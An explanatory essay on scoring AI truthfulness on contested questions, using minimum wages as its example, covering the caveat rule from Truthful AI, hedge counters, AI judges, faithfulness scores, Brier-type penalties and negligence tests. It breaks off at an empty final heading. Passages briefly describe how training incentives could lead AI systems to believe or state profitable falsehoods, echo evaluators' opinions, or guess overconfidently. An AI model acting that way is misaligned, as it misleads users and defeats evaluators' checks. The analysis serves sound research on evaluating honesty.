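# Scoring the truthfulness of AI statements when evaluators cannot settle the fact

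## The rule: let caveated claims pass, penalise overconfident ones

AI systems such as chatbots and search assistants make an enormous number of factual claims, some of them on matters where informed people disagree. Those claims are hard to grade for truthfulness because the grader does not know the right answer either. For example, economists have studied the effect of minimum wages on employment for decades and still disagree about how large it is and, in some settings, whether there is one.

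In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues (2021) propose what they call a plausible option for grading answers to such questions. Under this rule, the claim "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" is overconfident, and evaluators treat it as negligent. A system passes if it says that minimum-wage laws "do not seem to substantially reduce employment" in most places that have them, and adds that many people disagree with its reading of the evidence. Both answers lean the same way, but evaluators can treat them differently without knowing how minimum wages affect employment, which is the rule's main attraction.

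The second answer differs from the first in several ways at once. "Seem" is a hedge, wording that lowers the confidence of a claim, like "probably" in "it probably does not reduce employment". The remark about people who disagree is a caveat, an added statement that limits a claim or reports disagreement with it. "Most of these studies cover small increases" would also be a caveat. But "substantially" and "in most places" replace the original claim with a weaker one, which is more likely to be true however firmly a speaker asserts it. Read literally, the original claim covers any minimum wage, however high, and hardly any economist would accept that a legal minimum of ten times the average wage would not reduce employment. An evaluator could fail that claim as plainly false without considering how confidently it was stated. A cleaner test of the rule would use the same claim in both answers,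 such as "a ten per cent rise in the minimum wage does not reduce employment within two years", and vary only how sure the speaker sounds.

The caveat that many people disagree is also a factual claim, and it is much easier to check than the claim about employment. A survey of economists can show that they disagree even if no study can establish who is right.

### Truthfulness, honesty and negligence

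Evans and colleagues call a system honest if its statements match its beliefs and truthful if they match the world. If a system reports "It's a bird" and the object is a plane, the statement is untruthful whatever the system believed, but the system was still honest if it mistook the plane for a bird.

They chose truthfulness as the standard partly because evaluators can apply it without a theory of what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also saw a loophole in checking only for honesty. If false statements remain profitable, training may produce systems that believe them, and those systems would pass every honesty check. They saw problems with a standard based on harm too, since an evaluator would have to trace a statement's effects through other people's later decisions, and would overlook victims who never noticed the deception.

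Choosing a truthfulness standard over an honesty standard makes answers to contested questions harder to grade. Under an honesty standard, evaluators could grade the minimum-wage answer by estimating the system's credence (the probability it assigns to the claim) and comparing that with how sure it sounded. A truthfulness standard requires them to compare the answer with the facts, and they don't know the facts about minimum wages well enough to do so. The rule about caveats lets them keep using a truthfulness standard when they can't make that comparison.

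No system can avoid every falsehood, so the paper sets its standard at "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The paper judges feasibility by what contemporary systems can do, so the standard can rise as they improve. Hilton (2022), a researcher at OpenAI, adopted the same target in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, which proposes building truthful language models as practice for making much more capable AI do what people intend. Hilton argues that a plain falsehood often shows only that a model lacks some piece of knowledge, and that a questioner who probes the limits of that knowledge will always find one. A model is capable of avoiding negligent falsehoods, however, so developers can reasonably aim for a very low rate of them. Hilton's indicative figures were that 99.9% of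 a system's unhedged claims in ordinary use should be free of negligent falsehood, and that 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should fail to elicit one within ten exchanges of messages.

Those figures cover only unhedged claims. A developer could meet them by making the system more accurate or by making it hedge more, so Hilton added that the system should not typically hedge claims that most people would find it unreasonable to hedge. Hilton also conceded that negligence is more ambiguous than falsity.

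The term "negligent falsehood" can mislead, because a statement need not be false to count as one. The definition depends on how likely the statement was to be false given what the system could have known, much as a driver who runs a red light is negligent even if the crossing turns out to be empty. Evaluators can therefore find the flat minimum-wage claim negligent without showing that it is false. If research ten years later confirmed the claim, their finding would still have been correct when they made it.

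*Truthful AI* describes two kinds of evaluator. Certification bodies examine a system, ideally before its release, and assess whether it is robustly truthful across many statements. Adjudication bodies rule on particular statements that someone challenges after release. A person, a panel, an institution or another AI system could do either job. The caveat rule affects the two somewhat differently, because a certifier can choose its test questions and may avoid the most contested ones, while an adjudicator rules on whatever is challenged. On minimum wages, the challenger will often have a stake in the answer. In a forum discussion of *Truthful AI*, one contributor suggested that standards could be opt-in, with people choosing among several competing evaluation bodies for their AI systems. Two such bodies might well reach opposite verdicts on the same answer if only one of them regards the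 question as open.

### Three kinds of question

The rule applies to only some of the things a system might get wrong. Evans and colleagues separate questions by what the evaluators can know.

Evaluators can settle some questions by comparing the statement with a known answer, so these questions need no special rule. For example, the language model GPT-3 sometimes repeated common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. On such questions, a show of caution can do damage by creating false balance, which means presenting two views as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The statement "Scientists are divided over whether smoking causes lung cancer" sounds modest but misinforms in this way.

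Other questions, such as the paper's example of next year's weather, have no answer yet, but the evaluators agree on a probability. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next October, but evaluators can compare a statement with a reasonable estimate from climate records. If the records put the chance of rain at 40%, a system that says it will certainly rain is overconfident, even if it does rain. Because each day's weather is eventually known, evaluators can also check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them.

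With minimum wages, the evaluators don't even agree on a probability. One economist might put the chance that a moderate increase eliminates no jobs at 30%, another at 80%, and no future event will settle the question. The rule is meant for this third situation, in which the probability is as contested as the fact.

Evaluators can judge a statement overconfident without agreeing on how confident the speaker should be. They need only agree on the outer limits of reasonable confidence. A flat denial that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs sounds like 99% confidence or more. The economist at 30% and the economist at 80% disagree about how likely job losses are, but both consider 99% too high. Both would also reject near-certainty in the opposite direction, so the flat claim "Raising the minimum wage destroys jobs" fails for the same reason.

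The argument weakens as the range of opinion widens. Suppose a third economist puts the probability at 99% and can defend the figure. The flat denial is now within the range of expert opinion, so the evaluators must either let it pass or take a side in the dispute by deciding that this economist's view does not count.

### Why let the caveated version through

Evaluators who cannot settle a question could instead penalise statements that depart from their own best guess, or exempt contested questions from the standard. They could also require the system to abstain, or decline to answer, with a reply such as "I don't know whether minimum wages reduce employment."

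Exempting claims that evaluators cannot settle would leave a system free to assert, to millions of people and with complete assurance, whichever answer suited the company that runs it. Requiring the system to abstain would deprive users of what it can tell them, such as which way most of the studies point. Enforcing a best guess risks enforcing a wrong one, which is what most concerns Evans and colleagues. They note that every mechanism for judging truth makes errors, and that political interests may capture the mechanism and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even without capture, a fixed method of adjudication could turn one period's opinions into permanent doctrine.

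Their first reason for the rule is that evaluators who expect to make mistakes have good reason to prefer a rule under which mistakes do less harm. If evaluators wrongly judge a true claim false under a best-guess regime, AI systems will stop making it. Under the caveat rule, AI systems can still make the claim with a caveat, so users hear it and can look into the evidence.

The second reason is that the rule allows dissent from a mistaken consensus. In the paper's example, the prevailing view is that the Earth is flat, and a system that has worked out its real shape can still argue that it is round, provided it adds suitable caveats. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be free, and even encouraged, to propose unconventional theories within the bounds of truthfulness. They say the standard aims to prevent egregious untruths rather than enforce conformity.

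The flat-Earth case requires a much broader rule than the minimum-wage case. Evaluators in a society of convinced flat-Earthers would consider the shape of the Earth settled, so a rule that protects caveated claims only on unsettled questions would not protect a system that argues for a round Earth. To protect that system, evaluators must tolerate caveated dissent even on matters they feel sure about. The same tolerance would protect a system that argues today, with caveats, for a flat Earth. Evaluators can accept that consequence, or they can limit the rule to questions they consider open and lose its protection when a firmly held consensus is wrong.

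The example also shows a difference between caveats and hedges. The round-Earth system can report that most people disagree without losing accuracy, because most people in that society do disagree. But if it has excellent evidence, saying that the Earth "may perhaps" be round makes it sound less sure than it should be. Requiring hedges would therefore make a well-informed system understate what it knows, while requiring only a report of disagreement would let it stay confident. The passing answer about minimum wages contains both a caveat and a hedge, so the pair doesn't show which of them earned the pass.

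### The rule in steps

Put as a procedure, the rule asks an evaluator to do the following with a statement such as the one about minimum wages.

1. Decide that the question is unsettled, so that neither a known answer nor an agreed probability is available.
2. Read the statement's expressed confidence, meaning how sure it sounds from its wording, with its hedges and caveats taken into account.
3. Apply a penalty if the expressed confidence is higher than the state of the evidence allows, and otherwise let the statement pass.

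In Evans and colleagues' version, the last step has only two outcomes, negligent or allowed, and every "sufficiently" unconfident statement is allowed. They did not specify how much caution is sufficient. Hilton remarked that it was still unclear how a model should respond to controversial questions, and that the criteria suggested in *Truthful AI* were not yet precise enough to serve as training objectives. To train a model on the rule, a developer would need a way to measure the confidence a statement's wording expresses and a formula for penalising excess confidence.

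The procedure also favours underconfidence. According to a footnote in *Truthful AI*, lowering the confidence of a statement always makes a verdict of negligence less likely. A measure of calibration, by contrast, would count against a forecaster who gives a 50% chance to events that happen 90% of the time. The caveat rule doesn't penalise such underconfidence on contested questions, so a system designed only to avoid penalties never has a reason to sound sure.

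The discussion below starts with judging how confidently a claim is stated and setting the penalty, which are technical problems on which there is measurable progress. Deciding that a question is unsettled is harder. People who disagree about minimum wages may also disagree about whether the evidence has already settled the matter, so an evaluator who rules on that takes a side.

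## Reading how confident a statement is

To apply the rule, an evaluator has to estimate how much confidence a sentence expresses and compare that with a limit such as "no surer than 90%". Researchers estimate this by counting hedge words, asking another AI system to rate how sure the text sounds, or asking people. All three methods work best on short answers that contain a stock phrase, and answers about minimum wages are rarely like that.

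### Counting hedge words

A hedge counter counts the words in an answer that match a list of hedges such as "may" and "probably". *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a suite for auditing language models. The paper mainly addresses the statistical problem of having an AI agent look for patterns in another model's behaviour without reporting too many flukes, and hedging is one of its test cases. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, writes questions on contested subjects, such as whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation or what chiefly caused the Bronze Age collapse, and puts them to GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. An answer scores 1 if it contains no hedging markers and 0 if it contains any.

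The agent then names a subject on which it suspects overconfidence and tests whether more than 33% of the answers there lack markers. This baseline is based on the expectation that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67% of the time. It is lenient by the standard of the caveat rule, since the audit would not flag a model that stated one contested claim in three without hedging. Madras and colleagues use 100 fresh answers to confirm a pattern, so about 42 would have to lack markers for the excess over 33% to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

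Counting is cheap, gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of seed oils. But it ignores what a marker is attached to. Consider two invented answers to the question of whether minimum wages cost jobs:

- "Minimum wages may be popular, but raising them destroys jobs, and nobody who has looked at the data doubts it."
- "Seven of the twelve studies found no job losses and five found some. Economists disagree about which of them to trust."

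The first answer passes because it contains the word "may", which qualifies a point about popularity and not the claim about jobs. The second answer is more careful but fails because it contains no ordinary hedge. Somebody could add "disagree" to the list, but then "only fools disagree" would also count as a hedge. Caveats can take almost any form, so no list of words will cover them all. The suite also has a routine that detects disclaimers, but the test for unhedged claims uses only the hedge count.

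Length distorts the result too. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a marker, independently of the others, 27% of three-sentence answers and 88% of twenty-sentence answers will contain at least one. A long-winded model would therefore look more cautious than a terse one even if both were equally confident. A certifier can allow for this by comparing answers of similar length across many questions, but an adjudicator, who has to rule on one challenged statement, learns very little from a count.

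### AI judges of decisiveness

An AI judge can account for which claim a hedge applies to. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) prompt GPT-5 to split an answer into separate assertions and rate each one's decisiveness, or how certain it sounds, from 0 to 1. They take the scale from psycholinguistic research on the probabilities people associate with verbal expressions. "Possible" covers 0.4 to 0.55, "likely" 0.55 to 0.7, "very likely" 0.8 to 0.9, and "certain" anything above 0.9. An assertion without a hedge belongs at the top of the scale. In the first invented answer, a judge of this kind could rate the remark about popularity as possible and the claim about jobs as certain.

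To check the judge, the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their labels, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. That correlation is high, but the answers were fairly easy to rate. They came from a model that Eikema and colleagues had fine-tuned to use phrases from the scale, and nearly all such answers make a single assertion, such as who directed a film. Rank correlation also ignores the level of the ratings. If the judge rated everything 0.2 lower than people do, the correlation could still be perfect, but statements that people hear as 95% sure would fall below a 90% limit.

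The caveat rule needs a limit at each end of the scale. The scale runs from "impossible" to "certain", so it records how probable a speaker makes a claim sound, not how sure the speaker sounds. Suppose a system says "It is impossible that minimum wages reduce employment". A judge that takes the assertion to be "minimum wages reduce employment" will rate this emphatic statement near 0, and an evaluator who penalises only high ratings will miss it.

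### The faithfulness score

Eikema and colleagues use decisiveness as one half of a faithfulness score, which they adopt from work that Yona and colleagues published in 2024. The other half is the model's own confidence. To estimate it, they put the same question to the model repeatedly and have a judge check how many of the replies contradict the assertion. If three replies in twenty contradict it, the model's confidence is 0.85. For an answer with n assertions, the score is

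F = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |D(a) − C(a)|

where D(a) is the decisiveness of assertion a, C(a) is the model's confidence in it, and the sum runs over all the assertions. F equals 1 when the wording matches the model's confidence throughout, and it falls as the gaps widen.

Suppose a model's answer is: "The United States introduced a federal minimum wage in 1938. Raising it would not reduce employment." Neither sentence is hedged, so D is 1 for both. None of twenty further replies contradicts the date, so C is 1 for the first claim. Nine contradict the claim about employment, so C is 0.55 for the second. The gaps are 0 and 0.45, their mean is 0.225, and F is 0.775. If the second sentence had been "It is possible that raising it would not reduce employment", the judge might have set its D at 0.5. The second gap would then shrink to 0.05, and F would rise to 0.975.

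The averaging makes F a poor basis for a penalty. If the model added eight undisputed dates to its original answer, F would rise to 0.955 with the overconfident claim still in place. Such padding wouldn't help if evaluators instead checked each claim individually for negligent falsehood, in the context of the claims before it, as *Truthful AI* suggests.

A bigger difficulty is that F measures whether the wording fits the model's uncertainty and ignores the evidence about minimum wages. A model that has learned from one-sided text might give the same flat denial of job losses in all twenty replies. C and D would both be 1, and F would be a perfect 1. If the model instead called its conclusion "likely", D would drop to about 0.65 and F would drop with it, so the score would penalise the caution that the caveat rule asks for. F is closer to a test of honesty than of truthfulness, and it uses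 consistency across replies as a proxy for belief. An evaluator applying the caveat rule can keep D, discard C, and compare D with the outer limits of reasonable confidence.

Eikema and colleagues sorted answers into ten bands by the model's confidence and averaged F across the bands, so that a model could not score well just by sounding sure whenever its replies agreed. A score of 0.5 on this version means that wording and confidence are unrelated. Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 on general-knowledge questions, and between 0.55 and 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. Fine-tuning on answers whose hedges matched the model's confidence raised the best of them to 0.79. Before these changes, an evaluator could have inferred almost nothing about these models' consistency from their wording, though they may not represent the largest models.

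Developers can also deliberately make a system's wording differ from its credence. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes short notes from its own knowledge, for use alongside a retrieved text. A second component estimates how likely each note is to be true and attaches a verbal hedge. The reward that determines the hedge gives more weight to useful notes, so the hedge reflects double the estimated odds for a useful note and a quarter of them for a peripheral one. If a note has an even chance of being true, its hedge therefore stands for a probability of 2/3 if the note is useful and 1/5 if it is peripheral. A reader who took these hedges as plain probabilities would overestimate the system's confidence in the useful note and underestimate its confidence in the peripheral one.

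### One sentence, many readings

A single decisiveness rating does not show how much readers differ. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the confidence of a statement as a spread of readings. Three small open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each rate a response's confidence three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, to the nine scores. The curve's mean gives the typical reading, and its concentration shows how closely the readings agree.

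When a rule sets a limit, the spread of readings can matter as much as the mean. Suppose two answers both have a mean reading of 70%. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, practically nobody takes the speaker to be more than 90% sure. If it is 20 points, the fitted curve puts about one reading in six above 90%. An evaluator who looked only at the mean would treat the two answers alike, even though a substantial minority would think the speaker of the second was nearly certain.

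Nine scores from three models are not a sample of the public, so Yeh and colleagues tried to bring the judges closer to human perception. They put a list of human ratings, with means and standard deviations, into the prompt rather than training the judges on such ratings. The ensemble's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on a benchmark by Tao and colleagues, but the list in the prompt came from the same source as the benchmark. The result is therefore better evidence that the judges can use ratings they are given than that they can score unfamiliar phrasing.

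The prompt also tells the judges to score a guess or an abstention near 0, but to score a sentence near 100 if it firmly says there is too little information to answer. By that rule, "The existing studies cannot settle whether minimum wages reduce employment" counts as highly confident. This is a fair reading of the tone, but the speaker is confident about the studies and has made no claim about employment. An evaluator who compared the score with a limit meant for claims about employment would fail a cautious answer. To be useful here, a judge has to report which claim the confidence is about.

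### Keeping tone and correctness apart

A judge's opinion about a subject, such as minimum wages, can affect its rating of how confident a statement sounds. A hedge can also lead a grader to mark down a correct answer. Yeh and colleagues take precautions against both problems. They tell the confidence judges to ignore what they know about the subject. To compile a table of hedging phrases, they put each phrase in a sentence the judges cannot check, such as "The neighbour is home". They use a separate model to grade correctness and tell it to ignore linguistic cues. Without that instruction, a grader might accept "Canberra" as the capital of Australia but reject "It's probably Canberra".

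However, a grader may not follow its instructions. Evaluators could test this directly by giving it the same correct answers with and without hedges and counting how many verdicts change, but only on questions where they know the right answer. They would then have to assume that a grader that treats hedged answers about capital cities fairly also does so for minimum wages, where it might lean more strongly towards one view. The assumption matters because a developer who used a biased grader to train a system would reward the flat statements that the caveat rule penalises.

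A mechanical check of correctness avoids this bias but introduces a different error. Eikema and colleagues count an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. By this measure, the accuracy of their largest model fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points after it was fine-tuned to hedge. But the method would also give full credit for "It is unlikely that Woody Allen directed the film" when he did direct it, because the answer contains his name.

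### Confident probabilities and unconfident claims

None of these methods separates the probability a speaker gives from the speaker's confidence in that probability. *Truthful AI* illustrates the difference with a speaker who claims to have considered all the relevant evidence and concludes that God is "exactly 72% likely to exist". The number is moderate, but the speaker implies that further evidence would hardly change it and that the listener has little reason to consult anyone else. An unconfident claim encourages the listener to check other sources rather than defer to the speaker. According to *Truthful AI*, evaluators can find a confident probability negligently false whether it is too high or too low.

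A hedge counter with "likely" on its list would pass the sentence about God, and a judge of decisiveness would score it 0.72, in the band that Eikema and colleagues label "quite likely". Neither would account for the word "exactly", which is the main source of the overconfidence. The spread of readings in Yeh and colleagues' method also misses it, because readers may agree closely that the speaker means 72% however weakly the evidence supports that number.

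For minimum wages, the distinction lets evaluators check how confident a statement is without knowing the answer. The two economists put the chance of no job losses at 30% and 80%. The answers "roughly 70%, though economists differ a good deal" and "exactly 72%, and no further study will change that" both fall inside that range, but only the first makes clear that the range is wide. Evaluators can fault the second because such a precise and final figure is hard to reconcile with a gap of fifty percentage points between competent people who have read the same studies.

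### Strict and loose readings

Researchers check AI judges against human ratings, but human raters also have discretion. In the forum discussion of *Truthful AI*, one commenter illustrated this with two verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact gave a rating of False to Donald Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and Half True to Joe Biden's statement that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you".

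Both statements are universal if taken literally, so a single gun or a single infection refutes them. Taken loosely, they mean that there were very few guns and that transmission is rare. The commenter could see arguments for either reading but no credible case for reading Trump strictly and Biden loosely. A rater who can choose the reading can in effect choose the verdict without publishing anything factually wrong.

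A commenter replied in the thread that Trump's statement deserved a medium-large penalty and Biden's a medium one. The commenter argued that "whatsoever" is the opposite of a caveat because it stresses that the speaker means the words literally. On the commenter's scale, "there were very few guns" is not bad, "there were no guns" is somewhat bad, and "there were no guns whatsoever" is worse. For the coronavirus claims, "cannot spread it to you" is in the middle and "can never spread it to you" is at the bad end.

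The defender's opponent disputed that last step, arguing that "cannot" and "can never" mean practically the same thing and that "cannot" is stronger than a plain denial. Someone with no plans to visit Liverpool can truthfully say "I will not go to Liverpool this year", but "I cannot go" is false if trains are running. On this view, Biden's wording was, if anything, the stronger. The defender answered that "cannot" may be short for "cannot, as a rule of thumb", and that listeners would find it harder to take "can never" that way.

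Both sides were making claims about how listeners understand English, and evaluators can investigate those claims without ruling on guns or vaccines. *Truthful AI* proposes using such findings in the score. Evaluators list the plausible interpretations of a statement and weight each one by how likely listeners are to take it that way. They give each interpretation an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and add up the weighted scores. The paper's example is the statement that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, which is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. If height got 80% of the weight, the statement would score 0.8.

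The same method works for the PolitiFact pair, here with invented numbers. Both statements score 0 on the strict reading; suppose that both score 0.7 on the loose one. If listeners give the loose reading of "cannot spread it to you" a weight of 60%, Biden's statement scores 0.42. If they give the loose reading of Trump's statement a weight of only 10% because of "whatsoever", it scores 0.07. A gap between the verdicts would then be justified. But if a survey showed that listeners take "cannot" just as strictly as "no guns whatsoever", both statements would score 0.07, and the commenter's complaint would be valid.

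*Truthful AI* also recommends separating interpretation from the assessment of truth, partly so that different evaluators assess the same interpretation. In a case like this one, the people interpreting the statements could work without knowing who made them. That would remove the most obvious source of political bias, although they could often still guess the speaker's side from the topic.

The weights still depend on whose understanding counts. Supporters of a politician may take a sweeping remark loosely while opponents take it literally, so surveying the two groups would produce different scores. The paper suggests defining an interpretation's weight as how probable listeners think it is that the system, if asked to clarify, would say it had meant that interpretation. A system's reputation could then affect its score, because users who know that it speaks loosely would expect it to say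 it meant the milder interpretation.

Whether the caveat rule applies to "Minimum wages do not cost jobs" can depend on how the evaluator reads the statement. The strict reading covers every minimum wage, however high, and evaluators can reject it without a special rule. The loose reading covers only the usual levels, and economists disagree about whether it is true. A measure of expressed confidence would rate both readings the same because neither is hedged. The evaluator therefore has to choose a reading, or assign weights to both, before asking whether the speaker sounded too sure.

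## Computing a penalty without a known answer

After inferring a probability from a statement's wording, an evaluator needs a formula to convert it into a penalty. Forecasters have had good formulas since the 1950s, but these require the true answer as an input. On minimum wages, evaluators don't have that answer, so they have to substitute something else, and their choice determines which statements get the lowest penalty.

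### Scoring when the answer is known

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the squared gap between the reported probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false:

Brier loss = (p − x)²

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain loses 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is c. The loss it should expect from reporting p is then

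c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster reports, and the term before it is zero only when p equals c. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting its real credence, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper because every other report does worse. Under a merely proper rule, some other report may do equally well.

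The Brier score also penalizes a kind of deception that a calibration check misses. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a system that assigns 90% to nine clearly true statements and to one clearly false one. The system looks perfectly calibrated because nine of the ten statements are true, but it has seriously misled its listeners about the false one. Its Brier loss is 0.01 on each true statement and 0.81 on the false one, for a total of 0.90. A system that reported what it knew about all ten would have a total loss near zero.

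A different scheme suits systems that give answers without probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling the model a confidence target t along with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure, and −0.2 for one that is 70% sure. Answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds t.

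Kalai and colleagues designed the scheme to remove an incentive to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence targets on four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. When each wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. With the 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were correct, although it had been instructed to answer only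 if it was more than 75% sure.

This is good evidence of overconfidence, and the researchers got it without judging anyone's tone, but they had an answer key. Without one, an evaluator has no x for the Brier score and cannot mark an answer wrong under the confidence-target scheme. The scheme also scores only the decision to answer, so "probably Canberra" earns the same point as "Canberra". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete, and that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging or leaving out details.

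### An evaluator's credence in place of the fact

The obvious substitute for the fact is the evaluator's own credence, q. An evaluator who gives the claim a probability of q can work out the Brier loss to expect from a report of p:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The algebra is the same as before, except that q replaces the forecaster's credence. The best report is now p = q, whatever the system's own credence is.

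Suppose a system has analysed payroll records that the evaluator has not seen, and has a well-founded credence of 0.9 that a ten per cent rise in the minimum wage causes no job losses. The evaluator's credence is 0.5. If the system is scored against the evaluator's opinion, its expected loss is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 for reporting 0.9 and only 0.25 for reporting 0.5, so honesty increases its expected loss by 0.16. If it could be scored against the fact, it would expect to lose 0.09 by reporting 0.9 and 0.25 by reporting 0.5. Honesty would then reduce its expected loss by 0.16, so replacing the fact with the evaluator's opinion reverses the incentive without changing its size.

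The confidence-target scheme fails in the same way. With t at 0.75, a system that is 0.9 confident in its answer has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 if somebody will eventually mark the answer against the fact. An evaluator with a credence of 0.5 would give the same answer an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Training the system on such scores would teach it to answer when the evaluator's credence exceeded the target and to abstain otherwise.

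Rewarding agreement does little harm if the evaluator knows more than the system. For example, if a system's forecast of rain in London next October departs from the climate records, the forecast is probably mistaken, and pulling it back towards the records improves it. *Truthful AI* therefore says that evaluators should understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they judge. If a system knows more, the evaluators must either penalise claims they cannot verify, which deprives users of what the system has worked out, or assume that the claims are correct, which leaves the system free to lie. When Evans and colleagues wrote the paper in 2021, they could say that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but they expected this to change.

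More knowledgeable evaluators would not be enough to settle the minimum wage question. The two economists who put the chance of no job losses at 0.3 and 0.8 have read the same studies. A report of 0.8 adds 0.25 to the penalty if the first economist judges it and nothing if the second does. If the system cannot tell which economist will judge it, its best report is 0.55, which neither economist believes and the system may not believe either.

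### Giving severe falsehoods more weight

*Truthful AI* does not use the Brier score for this purpose. It starts from the accuracy score, which for a clear claim can be the probability that it is true. A footnote then offers a formula for how badly a statement violates the standard:

severity = (1 − accuracy)^a

The exponent a sets how sharply the penalty rises as a statement gets further from the truth. Without it, a long run of half-truths could add up to a larger penalty than a clear lie. Evans and colleagues instead want sanctions to fall mainly on claims that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth.

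In the forum discussion of *Truthful AI*, a contributor posted a draft protocol for "counting microlies" that the published paper had left out. The protocol raises falsity to the fourth power (a = 4) because, the contributor explained, one definitely false statement seems a much worse violation than four statements that are each 75% true. With a = 1, the two would be equally bad, since the false statement scores 1 and the other four score 0.25 each. With a = 4, the false statement still scores 1, but the other four together score about 0.016. The contributor called four a best guess, based on thinking through a few examples, and was sure it was not optimal.

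On contested questions, the exponent can greatly reduce the severity of the very statements that the caveat rule is meant to catch. If an evaluator gives the flat claim that minimum wages do not reduce employment a 0.5 chance of being true, its severity with a = 4 is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, compared with 1 for a certain falsehood. The exponent also magnifies disagreement among evaluators, so the choice of evaluator matters far more. With a = 1, the economist at 0.3 and the economist at 0.8 would put the severity of the same claim at 0.7 and 0.2, a ratio of 3.5. With a = 4, they would put it at 0.24 and 0.0016, a ratio of 150.

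The formula also has no separate term for hedges. If accuracy is only the probability that minimum wages eliminate no jobs, "they probably eliminate no jobs" scores the same as "they eliminate no jobs". The paper says that evaluators must take expressed confidence into account and that a falsehood is much less severe if the system notes its uncertainty, but it doesn't say how much less.

One way to define accuracy is as the probability that a statement's wording gives to the true answer. A statement that sounds 70% sure of a claim would have an accuracy of 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Setting a = 2 then reproduces the Brier score, while the other exponents distort reports even when the answer is known. With a = 1, a system whose credence is 0.9 gets its lowest expected penalty by claiming certainty. With a = 4, its best report is about 0.68, because the penalty for a confident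 mistake is so large that understating its credence lowers the expected penalty. An exponent that is good at deterring flagrant falsehoods is therefore poor at getting systems to say how sure they are.

### The test for negligence

A severity score doesn't show that a system was negligent. The falsehood may have been impossible to recognise at the time, because the evidence came later or because detecting the error took more effort than any ordinary system could make. *Truthful AI* deals with this by comparing the statement with what other AI systems could have managed.

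One version compares a system's statement with the statements similar systems would make. For example, a sales system might claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if nearly every other sales system would describe the hats much more accurately or answer "I don't know". The comparison fails where a single product dominates a market, or where all the systems face the same commercial incentive to exaggerate.

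The other version uses the accuracy scores. Evaluators train a group of benchmark AI systems to approximate the evaluators' scores, with limits on computing resources to keep the comparison fair. A statement is negligent only if the evaluators and the benchmark both score it below a set threshold. Evaluators do not consider the capability of the system being judged, because companies could otherwise escape liability by deploying systems that are weak or only seem weak.

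The verdict on the flat minimum-wage claim depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the claim would count as negligent if scored by the economist who gives it a probability of 0.3, but not if scored by the one who gives it 0.8. If unhedged claims had to reach 0.9, the claim would fall short by either economist's estimate and by any benchmark between the two. The stricter threshold gives the verdict the caveat rule calls for, and evaluators can apply it even if they disagree about minimum wages.

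The benchmark protects a system from hindsight and from judges with far greater resources, but offers little protection from biased judges. Because the evaluators train the benchmark to reproduce their own scores, a panel that leans one way on minimum wages will tend to produce a benchmark that leans the same way. A low score from the benchmark then adds almost no independent evidence to a low score from the panel.

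The paper makes an exception for statements of probability. Suppose a system puts the chance of no job losses at 0.3. Evaluators with access to later evidence put it at 0.1, while the benchmark estimate, based on the evidence available when the system made its statement, is 0.6. The system's figure is higher than the evaluators' and lower than the benchmark, so it might score poorly against both. Yet it is closer to the evaluators' figure than the benchmark is. The paper therefore never counts a probability between the two estimates as negligent.

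The exception creates a range of safe answers, here from 0.1 to 0.6. Its width depends on how far the benchmark falls short of the evaluators, not on how much informed people disagree. If a well-trained benchmark gives a probability of 0.55 and the evaluators give 0.5, the safe range is only five percentage points wide. The system with the payroll records and a credence of 0.9 is well outside it.

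### Less confidence is always safer

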